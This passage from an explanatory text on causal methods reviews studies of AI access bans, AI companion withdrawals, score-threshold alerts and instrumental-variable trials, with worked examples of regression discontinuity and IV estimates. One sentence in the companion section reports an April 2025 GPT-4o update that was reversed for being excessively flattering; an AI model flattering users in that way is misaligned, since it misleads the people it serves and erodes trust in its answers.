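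Bonabi and colleagues found close to the opposite. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 10%, and the loss was concentrated among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. The number of new programming languages people used fell by 8.4%, though this was marginally significant (p < 0.10).

None of the weekly differences before the ban is statistically significant, but together they suggest a downward trend. Italian output was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it, and was roughly level for the final month. If a straight line through the eight weeks before the ban is extended into the ban, it puts Italian output about 5% below that last week, which matches the average of the four weekly estimates during the ban. An existing trend could therefore account for the whole fall. The best evidence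 against this is that Italian output went back up when ChatGPT returned, whereas a trend would have continued. The recovery makes it fairly likely that the ban had some effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

The interval is also too narrow, for much the same reason as in the Change.org study. It was calculated as if programmers were independent, although the ban affected one of the three countries.

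### Why one ban gave several answers

Differences in timing and measurement explain only some of the disagreement. The 2024 paper's main outcome would miss a fall from ten changes a day to eight, because the programmer is still active that day. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky found a similar pattern when they counted actions instead. A delayed effect can't explain all of the disagreement either, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of 8% in the first week alone.

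The papers also define newer users differently. The 2024 paper's group is about half of the sample and includes people with six years on GitHub, while *Beyond Code* uses the newest quarter. The ban might have hurt absolute beginners and helped people with a few years' experience, but Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in output among the middle half of users by time on GitHub. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since each paper splits its sample several ways and looks at several outcomes.

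The papers also disagree about what programmers could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both, which would mean neither was available at the time. GitHub Copilot was available throughout. To see whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They treat these declines as similar, and the difference could be chance, but a smaller decline in the fully supported languages is what one would expect if some people had switched.

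Bonabi and colleagues summarise their results as the benefits of having ChatGPT: 6.4% more output and 9.6% more knowledge sharing, which covers reviewing code, reporting issues and joining discussions. The output figure is a loss with its sign reversed, and the example of the programmer who forgot commands shows why that step is unsafe. The knowledge-sharing figure is harder to defend, because knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. It was 9.6% higher in the four weeks after the ban than in the eight weeks before it, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access can't explain the difference. The increase might be people catching up on postponed reviews, or something unrelated, and much of it comes from a single week in mid-May.

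*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, made a tighter comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts covering the same firm. The Italian analysts issued relatively fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. Bad news about an Italian firm can't explain this, because it would reach both groups, but a public holiday in Italy could. The study also used software that detects AI-written text, and found that the Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. The GitHub papers have no such measure, so it is hard to know how much AI use their estimates correspond to.

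The Italian studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect a similar ban would have today, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few people relied on it for their work. They also show that even when a ban on a popular product is sudden, its date is nearly accidental and there are millions of data points, researchers can still disagree about whether it helped or hurt beginners.

### When an AI companion changes or disappears

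Losing an AI companion may cause grief rather than the lost time that comes with losing a work tool. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o, an older model that some users regarded as a friend or partner. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines this change and 29 others to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, character or model, and four were updates to the model behind a companion that stayed available.

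Do and colleagues searched the news for changes to 79 apps with at least a million downloads, and ran another search for services that had already closed. They included an event only if the company caused it and it affected people who already had a relationship with the AI. Unless users lost the companion altogether, the event also needed a documented backlash. The backlash requirement is a problem because choosing events that upset users and then measuring how upset they were will exaggerate the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their list may contain too many controversial events.

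Nineteen events had a clear date and a Reddit forum active enough to analyse. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, and used software to label those that sounded anxious, stressed, depressed, lonely or suicidal. They took two further measures from a list of words associated with grief. They fitted an interrupted time series model to the daily figures, with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as control series.

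Their model estimates all nineteen events together. Each event has its own trend and its own jump, but the model assumes that the jumps vary around a common average. An event with few posts and an extreme result therefore gets an estimate closer to that average, which reduces the influence of noise. These are the average jumps for three of the labels:

| Language in posts | Change in odds at the event | 95% interval |
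|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |

If 2% of posts sounded suicidal before an event, an 11.5% increase in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%, a small change. The interval includes zero, but Do and colleagues still count the increase as a finding because they used a different rule, which limits the expected share of findings with the wrong sign to 5%. Neither loneliness nor depression met that rule on average.

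The jumps were larger when a change took away something that users needed to continue the relationship, as the removal of GPT-4o did. In those events the odds of suicidal language rose by 46% more than in the others (interval 10% to 91%), and the odds of lonely language by 35% more. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. These comparisons depend on few events, since only eight of the original thirty left the relationship intact and only eight came with any help. The averages also don't measure how much distress the removal of GPT-4o itself caused.

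### What posts can say about distress

The share of distressed posts on a forum can rise without anybody feeling worse, if contented users leave. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day, of which 20 sound suicidal. A company shuts down its AI companion, and half of the contented users stop posting because they have nothing left to talk about. The forum now has 510 posts a day, and 20 still sound suicidal, so their share has risen from 2% to 3.9%. Wilder and Zhou recommend reporting how the population changed around an event, which on a forum would mean following the same people before and after. Do and colleagues instead analysed daily totals for whole communities, partly to protect users' privacy.

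The labels are also rough. The software looks for words and short phrases that are common on forums such as r/SuicideWatch, and was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of suicidal posts and 90% of other posts, and that 10 in every 1,000 posts are suicidal. It would flag 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the other 990, so most of the flagged posts would be false alarms. A steady rate of false alarms wouldn't create a jump, but the rate could rise after users lose a companion, because they often describe the loss as a death and the software could easily mistake mourning a chatbot for suicidal thoughts.

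The reason for a change can also be a confounder. Safety or legal pressure prompted fifteen of the thirty events. For example, after intense pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. News coverage of a suicide could make posts on a forum sound more anxious and suicidal even without a new restriction. The single start date is another simplification. Some changes came in gradually, and OpenAI reversed within days an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

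The study is good evidence that these communities get upset when companies change or remove a companion, and weaker evidence of how much individual people suffer. It doesn't show that the companions had been good for their users. In the earlier Reddit study by Yuan and colleagues, suicidal language increased among people who started using Replika, relative to people who didn't. Suicidal language didn't fall after the withdrawals, as it should have if losing a companion were the reverse of gaining one. Neither estimate is strong, but a product could quite possibly harm people both when they start using it and when they lose it. If so, a regulator that finds a companion harmful would still have reason to phase it out slowly, with warning and support.

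### Two opportunities from 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If it had cut off only foreign nationals, American customers would have been an obvious comparison group. The government partly reversed the order on 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

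The most natural comparison is between customers who had switched to Fable 5 and similar customers who had stayed with an older Claude model. A researcher could measure how much each group's work changed when Fable 5 went offline. The main confounder is enthusiasm for a new product. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) notes that the order came three days after the launch. People who try a model in its first three days are probably busier than usual that week, and would have slowed down afterwards even without the shutdown.

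Three days is also too short to form habits or lose skills, and customers could go back to whichever model they had used the week before. Researchers could therefore use the suspension to estimate how much better Fable 5 was than the alternatives, but not the effects of losing AI altogether. Fable 5's return is even harder to use, because customers got back a slightly different product on different days. Anthropic restored access gradually and added a new classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

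School bans last longer and affect people who have had time to form habits. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. New York's ban covers pupils in the last year of middle school but not those in the first year of high school. A researcher could measure how much test scores or reported loneliness changed in each year group relative to the same year group in 2025, then compare the two changes. Comparing changes accounts for high school pupils being older and having just moved to a new school.

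The main confounder in New York is any other change in September 2026 that affected only one of the two groups, such as a new middle school curriculum. The study would also measure the effect of the ban rather than the effect of AI, because a school district can't easily stop a 13-year-old from using a chatbot at home. If pupils still use a chatbot for homework, the ban could have little effect on their scores even if AI has a large one. Los Angeles has no exempt year group, so a study there would have to use other school districts for comparison, and synthetic control would be a reasonable way to combine them. The main weakness is that the district's reasons for acting could bias the comparison. If Los Angeles stopped AI use because its pupils had recently begun to struggle more than pupils elsewhere, a mix of districts that matched its earlier scores would be a poor guide to its later scores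 if AI use had continued.

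## Regression discontinuity at score thresholds

Bans and launches usually change access for a whole country or school district at once. Many AI systems instead score each case and act only when the score passes a cutoff. Moderation software uses a cutoff to decide which comments to delete, and hospital software uses one to decide when to call a doctor. Cases just below the cutoff can serve as a comparison group for those just above it.

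Suppose a hospital's software scores each patient's risk of getting worse from 0 to 100 and alerts staff at 65. Patients who trigger the alert are much sicker on average than patients who don't, so a simple comparison would make the alert look harmful. But a patient who scores 65.1 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64.9, and a slightly different blood pressure reading could have reversed their order. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the likely reason.

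Researchers call this method regression discontinuity, and the score is the running variable. Writing X for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome, the effect is the jump in the average outcome at the cutoff:

effect at c = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The downward arrow means approaching the cutoff from above, and the upward arrow means from below. The jump equals E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c], the average effect on people exactly at the cutoff, if both average potential outcomes change smoothly there. That assumption fails if anything else starts at a score of 65, such as a rule that moves patients to a different ward.

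### Estimating the jump

Few patients score exactly 65, so researchers fit a line on each side and compare where the two lines meet the cutoff. These figures are invented:

| Score | Alert | Share moved to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | no | 20% |
| 62 | no | 22% |
| 64 | no | 24% |
| 66 | yes | 18% |
| 68 | yes | 20% |
| 70 | yes | 22% |

On both sides of the threshold, the share of patients transferred rises by one percentage point for each extra point of risk score. At the threshold of 65, the line for patients below it reaches 25%, while the line for patients above it, extended back to 65, starts at 17%. The alert therefore cut transfers by eight percentage points. Comparing the group averages, 22% without alerts and 20% with them, would suggest a cut of only two points, because the patients with alerts were sicker.

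A single regression fits both lines:

Y = a + τ × D + b × (X − c) + d × D × (X − c) + ε

D is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it, τ is the jump, and d lets the two lines have different slopes. Researchers use only cases within a chosen distance of the cutoff, the bandwidth h, and often give each case a weight of 1 − |X − c|/h. With a bandwidth of 7, a patient at the cutoff has a weight of 1, a patient 3.5 points away has 0.5, and a patient 7 points away has 0.

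Widening the bandwidth reduces noise but can increase bias. If risk rises slowly up to a score of 50 and steeply after that, a straight line fitted to scores from 30 to 65 will underestimate risk at the cutoff, perhaps giving 21% instead of 25%. The estimated benefit would then be four percentage points instead of eight. A narrow bandwidth avoids most of this error but leaves fewer patients. Standard software can choose a bandwidth that balances bias and noise, and careful researchers also report results for other bandwidths.

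Two checks help show whether the groups are comparable. A density test compares the number of cases just above and just below the cutoff. If nurses who dislike the alerts retake readings until the score drops, too many patients will score 64 and too few 65, and those who still score 65 may be unusual. A covariate balance check runs the same regression with something the alert can't change, such as age, as the outcome. A jump in average age at a score of 65 would mean the two groups differ.

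In a sharp design, everyone above the cutoff gets the treatment and nobody below it does, while in a fuzzy design the cutoff only changes the probability of treatment. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) notes that fuzzy designs often arise when doctors don't follow a guideline for patients near its cutoff. Suppose 30% of patients scoring just below 65 get an urgent doctor's visit and 70% of those just above do, and transfers fall by four percentage points at the cutoff. If the alert affects transfers only through those visits, a visit reduces transfers by 4/0.4 = 10 points among patients who get one because of the alert. This calculation uses the cutoff as an instrument for the visit.

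### A deterioration alert at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a deployed alert. The software, the Epic Deterioration Index, calculates a risk score from 31 clinical measures every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, it sent the nurse and doctor an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. They didn't have to take any particular action.

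Stanford Hospital introduced the alert in four general medical units during 2021, and the study covers 9,938 patients admitted to those units up to November 2022. The running variable was each patient's highest score during the stay, up to the first serious event. The main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65.

The main outcome was whether a patient had any of three escalations: a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

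| Outcome | Jump at the cutoff, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The usual checks supported the design. The density test found no sign of manipulated scores, and there was no significant jump at the cutoff in age, other illnesses or the time from admission to the highest score. As a placebo test, Gallo and colleagues ran the same analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts. Among the 1,731 such patients near the cutoff, escalations were 2.7 points higher just above it, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1. The placebo and main estimates differ by about 13 points, more than chance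 would easily explain.

The result depends on the bandwidth. The standard procedure gave a bandwidth of 6.09 points, but the researchers thought an outlier had influenced it and used 7 instead. This made the estimated reduction smaller, at 10.4 points rather than 11.9. At bandwidths above 9 points, however, the confidence interval includes zero. Wider bandwidths include more patients and normally narrow the interval, so the estimate must have shrunk. Either the lines fit badly further from the cutoff, or the 10.4-point reduction is partly due to chance.

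The study also leaves unclear how much healthier the patients were. Staff decide when to call a rapid response team or transfer a patient to intensive care. A nurse and doctor who have just met to discuss a patient may see no need to call another team, so escalations could fall without any change in the patient's condition. Deaths would be better evidence, but the interval for deaths is compatible with the alert preventing about six per 100 patients near the cutoff, causing nearly six, or anything in between. The study tested the score, the alert and the meeting together, so it can't show how much the AI model contributed.

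### When an alert changes the score

Using a patient's highest score has a less obvious problem, because an alert can change later scores. Suppose the cutoff is 65, and a patient scores 65 in the morning and would have scored 80 that evening. A doctor responds to the alert and starts treatment, and the evening score is only 60. The patient's highest score is now 65, so this very sick patient falls in the group just above the cutoff. A patient who scores 64 in the morning gets no alert then and later scores 80, which is too far from the cutoff to be included in the comparison. Patients who were getting much worse therefore appear in the group just above the cutoff but not in the group just below it.

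Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works out how misleading this can be, using a model with two assessments. X is the first score, and Z is what the second score would be without an earlier alert. An alert at the first assessment lowers the second score by K, or raises it if K is negative. With A = 1 for patients who had that alert and A = 0 for the rest, the highest score is

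M = max(X, Z − K × A)

In Hait's main example, with the cutoff placed at 65, both scores are spread evenly between 30 and 100 and are unrelated to each other. Without an alert, the risk of a bad outcome rises from 20% for patients with a Z of 30 to 60% for patients with a Z of 100. An alert at either assessment cuts that risk by four percentage points. An early alert also moves the second score by 35 points, down for half the patients and up for the rest. Scores might go up because closer monitoring picks up worse readings. The risks near the cutoff are then:

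| Patients near the cutoff | Highest score just below 65 | Highest score just above 65 |
|---|---|---|
| First score near 65, second score lower | 30% | 36% |
| Second score near 65, first score lower | 40% | 36% |
| Average, with equal numbers in each row | 35% | 36% |

In the first row, patients just below the cutoff had no alert. Their second scores range from 30 to 65, which gives an average risk of 30%. Patients just above the cutoff had an early alert. Without it, some of their second scores would have been as high as 100, and their average risk would have been 40%. The alert reduces that risk to 36%. The analysis therefore finds that the alert raised risk by one percentage point, when it actually lowered it by four.

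A density test wouldn't reveal the problem in this example, because the number of patients who left the group just above 65 when their second scores rose equals the number who joined it. A narrower bandwidth doesn't help either. In simulations with 20,000 patients and an alert that had no effect on outcomes, the highest-score analysis found a significant effect 31% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Halving the bandwidth lowered that figure to 18%, but only because the estimates became noisier, and the average error stayed at about five points.

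A shift of 35 points is extreme. With shifts half as large, the four-point reduction would look like 2.75 points. The density test is also more useful if alerts can only lower later scores. In that case,

bias = share of patients just above the cutoff who are there only because of the alert × (their risk without the alert − the risk just below the cutoff)

If the share is 20% and the difference in risk is 10 points, the bias is two points. A researcher can estimate the share from the jump in the number of patients, then judge how large the difference in risk could plausibly be.

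A better solution is to record every score and alert with a timestamp, then use each patient's first score, which no alert can have affected. The design becomes fuzzy because some patients who start just below 65 trigger the alert later. In Hait's example half of them do, so the share of patients who ever get an alert jumps by 50 percentage points at the cutoff. Bad outcomes fall by two percentage points there, and dividing by 0.5 gives the true reduction of four points. This works only if early and late alerts are equally effective. The estimates were also about twice as variable in the simulations.

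Hait cites the Stanford study as motivation but does not reanalyse its data or judge its result. Gallo and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that alerts affected later scores. They found little or no delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and the highest score, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because if alerts lowered later scores, that first score would remain the highest. The placebo test can't rule it out either, since there were no alerts to affect the scores. Gallo and colleagues expected any such bias to make the alert look less effective than it was. This happens in Hait's main example, but in another version, where alerts raise every later score slightly, the four-point reduction appears to be 4.36 points. Repeating the Stanford analysis with first scores would be a useful check.

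### Accurate predictions with little measurable benefit

A system can predict people's outcomes well without improving them much. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies software that estimates each pupil's probability of finishing high school on time. Wisconsin launched it in 2012 so that schools could help pupils at risk of dropping out. The software adds a margin of error of about 0.03 on each side of the estimate. It labels pupils high risk if the whole range is below 0.785, low risk if the whole range is above it, and moderate risk otherwise.

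The labels predicted on-time graduation well. Among roughly 215,000 pupils, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. But these figures don't show whether the labels helped pupils. If schools had helped every high-risk pupil graduate on time, the predictions would have looked wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing pupils just above and just below each boundary, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

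| Change of label | Pupils near the boundary | Effect on graduating on time, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Both estimates point towards a benefit, but neither is statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. Its margin of error implies that the high-risk label would have had to raise graduation by about ten percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. About 17 in 100 moderate-risk pupils failed to graduate on time, so the label would have had to get more than half of them to do so. Even a five-point gain would matter a great deal, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

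If the labels did achieve little, the likely reason is how schools responded to them. The state recommends that schools help high-risk pupils first but doesn't require it, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act. They also found that individual predictions added little to what was known about pupils' schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chances of graduating on time, 61% did, compared with 68% when a model used only facts about schools and districts. Pupils who needed help were therefore fairly easy to find, and a more accurate model wouldn't have given schools more resources to help them.

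The estimates compare one label with another, so they don't give the effect of the whole system. A counsellor could see the scores of pupils on both sides of the boundary, and may have helped a pupil at 0.79 who would have gone unnoticed without the software.

### Learning about people further from the cutoff

The jump measures the effect only for people at the cutoff. Gallo and colleagues point out that staff may already notice patients with very high scores, so an alert would add little, while patients with low scores may gain little from one. The Stanford result therefore doesn't justify lowering the cutoff to 50.

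A tie-breaker design randomises treatment for people whose scores are near the cutoff. For example, a hospital could send alerts for every patient above 70, none below 60, and a random half of those in between. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) shows that researchers can then estimate the effect at any score in the randomised range, not only at the cutoff. The estimate at the cutoff also improves. In large samples, an ordinary regression discontinuity study needs about 2.8 times as many people to estimate that effect equally accurately.

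Randomising treatment near the threshold means that some people with higher scores miss out while some with lower scores are treated. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) calculates the trade-off between this short-term loss and a more precise estimate for a simple case, in which outcomes vary linearly with the score and the top-scoring half would normally be treated. Randomising the middle half of people by score cuts the variance of the estimate by more than half, and sacrifices a quarter as much short-term benefit as randomising everyone.

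That drawback is easier to accept when the cutoff is a rough judgement. In an earlier validation of Stanford's cutoff of 65, only about a fifth of flagged patients went on to have an escalation, and only about a fifth of escalations were among flagged patients. Programmes can also randomise near a cutoff because places are limited. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from a programme that scored unemployed people on their risk of staying out of work and required some of them to use re-employment services.

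### When people respond to the cutoff itself

A cutoff can change behavior on both sides of it, and the jump in outcomes at the cutoff misses any change that both sides share. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, show this with a scholarship experiment in Malawi. Some pupils could win about $10 by finishing in the top 15% in an exam, while a randomly chosen control group was offered no award. Sixth-grade pupils who just won the award scored about 0.42 higher on the study's scale in a test the following year than those who just missed it.

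Imai and colleagues then compared the pupils who just missed the award with control pupils of the same rank. Neither group received any money, but the pupils who had competed for it scored about 1.1 lower. A target that most pupils couldn't reach may have discouraged them. Adding this effect to the apparent benefit of winning suggests that the scholarship scheme lowered scores near the cutoff by about 0.7.

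The idea is more convincing than the evidence for it. The interval for the total effect includes zero (−1.26 to 0.89). The comparison also assumes that pupils would have had the same rank with or without an award to compete for, and the estimated benefit of winning is significant with one bandwidth but not with another.

Regression discontinuity can remain valid when people respond to the cutoff. A pupil who studies harder can raise her mark but can't choose to land just above the line, so pupils just on either side remain comparable. The jump in outcomes at the line still measures the effect of winning, but not the effect of holding the competition.

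### A distress score in a chatbot

Researchers could use the same method to study a safety feature in a chatbot. The closest real example comes from Facebook, which scores comments for incitement to violence, hides those above one cutoff and deletes those above a higher one. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments by American users. They used a fuzzy design because other systems and user reports also affect what Facebook removes. For each user, they took the first comment that scored close to a cutoff, so the score came before the action studied.

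Among people with no recent violations, having a comment deleted rather than hidden reduced the number of comments they posted over the next week by 4.6, from an average of about 13 just below the higher cutoff for deletion, where Facebook was already hiding comments. It also reduced the number that Facebook later hid or deleted by 0.12, from an average of 0.23. Posting less explains only part of this drop, because removals fell proportionally more than posting. But Facebook's own systems helped determine the number of removals, so users who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would also have looked better behaved. Hiding comments had no significant effect.

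A hypothetical chatbot scores each user's messages for distress from 0 to 100 and shows a crisis line number when the score reaches 80. A week later, the company asks users whether they have talked to another person about how they feel. Suppose 30% of users just below the cutoff say yes, compared with 34% just above it. If the two groups are otherwise comparable and equally likely to answer, showing the crisis line number led an extra four in every 100 users at the cutoff to talk to someone.

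The running variable should be the first score within a few points of 80, not the highest score in the conversation. Seeing the number could calm some users or make others stop confiding in the chatbot, and either response would change their later scores. The scores also need to be fine-grained. If the chatbot rated distress only from 1 to 10, the nearest groups would be a full category apart and might differ a lot. If the chatbot also switched to a more cautious model at 80, the four points would be the combined effect of the number and the switch.

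The jump at the cutoff wouldn't show whether talking to the chatbot had made users distressed, because users on both sides had been talking to it. It also wouldn't show how the crisis message affects someone who scores 98, who may need help most, or someone whose distress the software fails to detect. And it would miss users who learn to avoid certain words to keep from seeing the message. They might hide their distress from the chatbot altogether, and the company could find out how common this is only by comparing users who have the feature with users who don't.

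A company that has logged the scores could run this analysis without changing the product. To learn about less distressed users, it could also show the number to a randomly chosen half of those scoring between 70 and 80. Everyone above 80 would still see it, so nobody would lose help that the current rule provides.

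## Instrumental variables such as outages and offers of access

Giving everyone access to an AI system doesn't make users comparable with non-users, because people still decide for themselves how much to use it.

An instrument is a source of variation that changes how much people use a system and affects their outcomes only through that use. Suppose a university draws lots and offers half of its students a free subscription to a chatbot. A month later, 50% of students with the offer use the chatbot, compared with 10% of students without it, who pay for it themselves. Students with the offer average 48 on the loneliness scale and the others average 46. The offer raised use by 40 percentage points and loneliness by two points, which is the intention-to-treat effect. Write Z = 1 for students with the offer, Z = 0 for students without it, and D = 1 for students who use the chatbot. Then

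effect of use = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

or 2 / 0.40 = 5 points.

The division works because the offer can affect only the students whose chatbot use depends on it. Out of every 100 students, 10 would use the chatbot with or without the offer, and 50 wouldn't use it either way. The other 40 use it only if they get the offer, so they must account for the whole difference. An average difference of two points across 100 students is 200 points in total, or an average of five for each of the 40.

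This reasoning needs four conditions:

- **Relevance:** the offer changes use. A researcher can check this by comparing 50% with 10%.
- **Independence:** the offer is as good as random, which the lottery ensures.
- **Exclusion:** the offer affects loneliness only through use of the chatbot. This fails if the email announcing the offer also advertises a counselling service.
- **Monotonicity:** the offer pushes nobody the opposite way.

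The ratio can be misleading if the last condition fails. Suppose the offer leads 50 students in 100 to start using the chatbot, which makes each of them four points lonelier. It also deters 10 students who would have paid for the chatbot and become ten points lonelier by using it. Use rises by 40 percentage points, but average loneliness rises by only (50 × 4 − 10 × 10) / 100 = 1 point. The ratio is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 points, which is smaller than the effect of use on any of these 60 students.

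When all four conditions hold, the ratio gives the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people who changed their use because of the instrument. It leaves out students who would have paid for the chatbot anyway, who may be the most attached to it and the most likely to be harmed. It also leaves out students who turned the offer down, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the university made the chatbot compulsory. A different instrument would affect different people, as with an outage, which mostly interrupts regular users.

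### Alibaba's random offer

The Alibaba experiment in *Generative AI in Action* used a random offer of this kind. In January and February 2024, the company gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send, edit first or ignore. On an average day, an agent used a suggestion in 29% of chats, and 18% of agents never used any. Agents with lower customer ratings before the experiment tended to use the assistant more, so comparing heavy users with light users would have made the assistant look worse than it was.

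| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2, in percentage points | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Share of chats where the customer returned with the same problem within three days | no significant change | no significant change |

In the ratings data, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access on ratings, 0.042, by 0.228 gives an estimated effect of use of 0.184. Customers were slightly happier, but their problems came back just as often, perhaps because the assistant gave agents no new powers to fix them.

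The last column describes a change from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat. Only 6% of agents with access used them in every chat. The estimates therefore come from scaling up the effect of a change about a quarter that size, on the assumption that each further chat would benefit equally. If agents used suggestions where they helped most, the true effect of using them in every chat would be smaller than estimated.

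The exclusion condition is also uncertain, because an agent who read the diagnosis and typed her own reply counted as not having used the assistant. Any help she got from reading it would inflate the estimated effect of use. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind among agents who had access but never used a suggestion, but this is weaker evidence about agents who used some suggestions and only read others.

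The finding that the assistant disrupted top performers looks weaker on closer inspection. Access lowered ratings by an estimated 0.28 points among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings and raised them by 0.81 among the fifth with the worst. But sorting agents by past ratings can create some of this contrast, as in the study of Copilot at Microsoft. Ratings for the lowest group with access rose by 0.80 points between the two months, so the estimate of 0.81 can be right only if their ratings would not have improved without access. As the paper describes them, the regressions adjust for daily changes shared by all agents but not for changes specific to each fifth.

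### An offer that put students off

Even a random offer can violate the exclusion condition, as a trial in *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) shows. In a free online programming course in 2023, the researchers randomly offered 3,581 of 5,831 active students a chat window with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They announced it by email and added a button to the course's home page. Only 14.2% of the students offered access had used it by an optional exam nine days later.

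Among students who took the exam, those with the offer scored 0.91 percentage points higher. About 20% of those with the offer had used GPT-4, so the estimated effect of use is 0.91 / 0.20, or about 4.5 points. When the researchers used a statistical model to fill in scores for students who skipped the exam, the estimate rose to 6.86 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.30 to 14.13. With the filled-in scores, the estimated effect of the offer was 0.67 points. Dividing that by 14.2% would give only 4.7, so the 6.86 estimate depends partly on the model.

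But the offer also reduced the share of students who took the exam, from 48.4% to 44.1%. If the offer affected students only by getting them to use GPT-4, the 14.2% who used it would have to account for the whole fall, so using it would have cut their participation by 4.3 / 0.142 = 30 percentage points. Since 62% of them took the exam, this implies that about 93% would have taken it without GPT-4, although fewer than half of the students in the course did. The estimate of the fall is uncertain enough that the 93% could be nearer 74%, but more likely the announcement put off some students who never opened the tool. Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have made learners worry about their chances of getting a programming job.

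Nie and colleagues consider the exclusion condition reasonable for exam scores, and students who ignored the offer scored about the same as students who received no offer. But the offer also changed who took the exam, which is a problem because about one in eleven students who would have taken it without the offer skipped it. If those students would have averaged 77 and the rest 87, their absence alone would explain the 0.91-point difference. The trial is better evidence that the offer reduced participation than that GPT-4 improved learning.

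### ChatGPT outages in a programming course

Without a lottery, researchers have to argue that the instrument is as good as random. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) use as their instrument the share of a household's 2021 browsing that was on sites ChatGPT could easily replace. Their regression results imply that adopting ChatGPT led to an increase in leisure browsing of about 4.5 times between 2022 and 2024, relative to not adopting it. An effect that large is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. Leisure browsing may have been changing differently anyway among households with different browsing habits in 2021, even after the study's adjustments for income, age, location and types of site visited.

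Outages are easier to defend as instruments, since a fault at OpenAI has little to do with which student is struggling. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) uses them to study 6,594 answers from 113 students on two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The students had three days to finish each assignment and could submit code for each question as often as they liked.

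The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from the students' code. They gave each question to the same version of ChatGPT 50 times and scored each student's final answer on its similarity to the closest of the 50 results, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical code. The average score was 0.42. To measure past use, they added up a student's similarity scores on all earlier questions.

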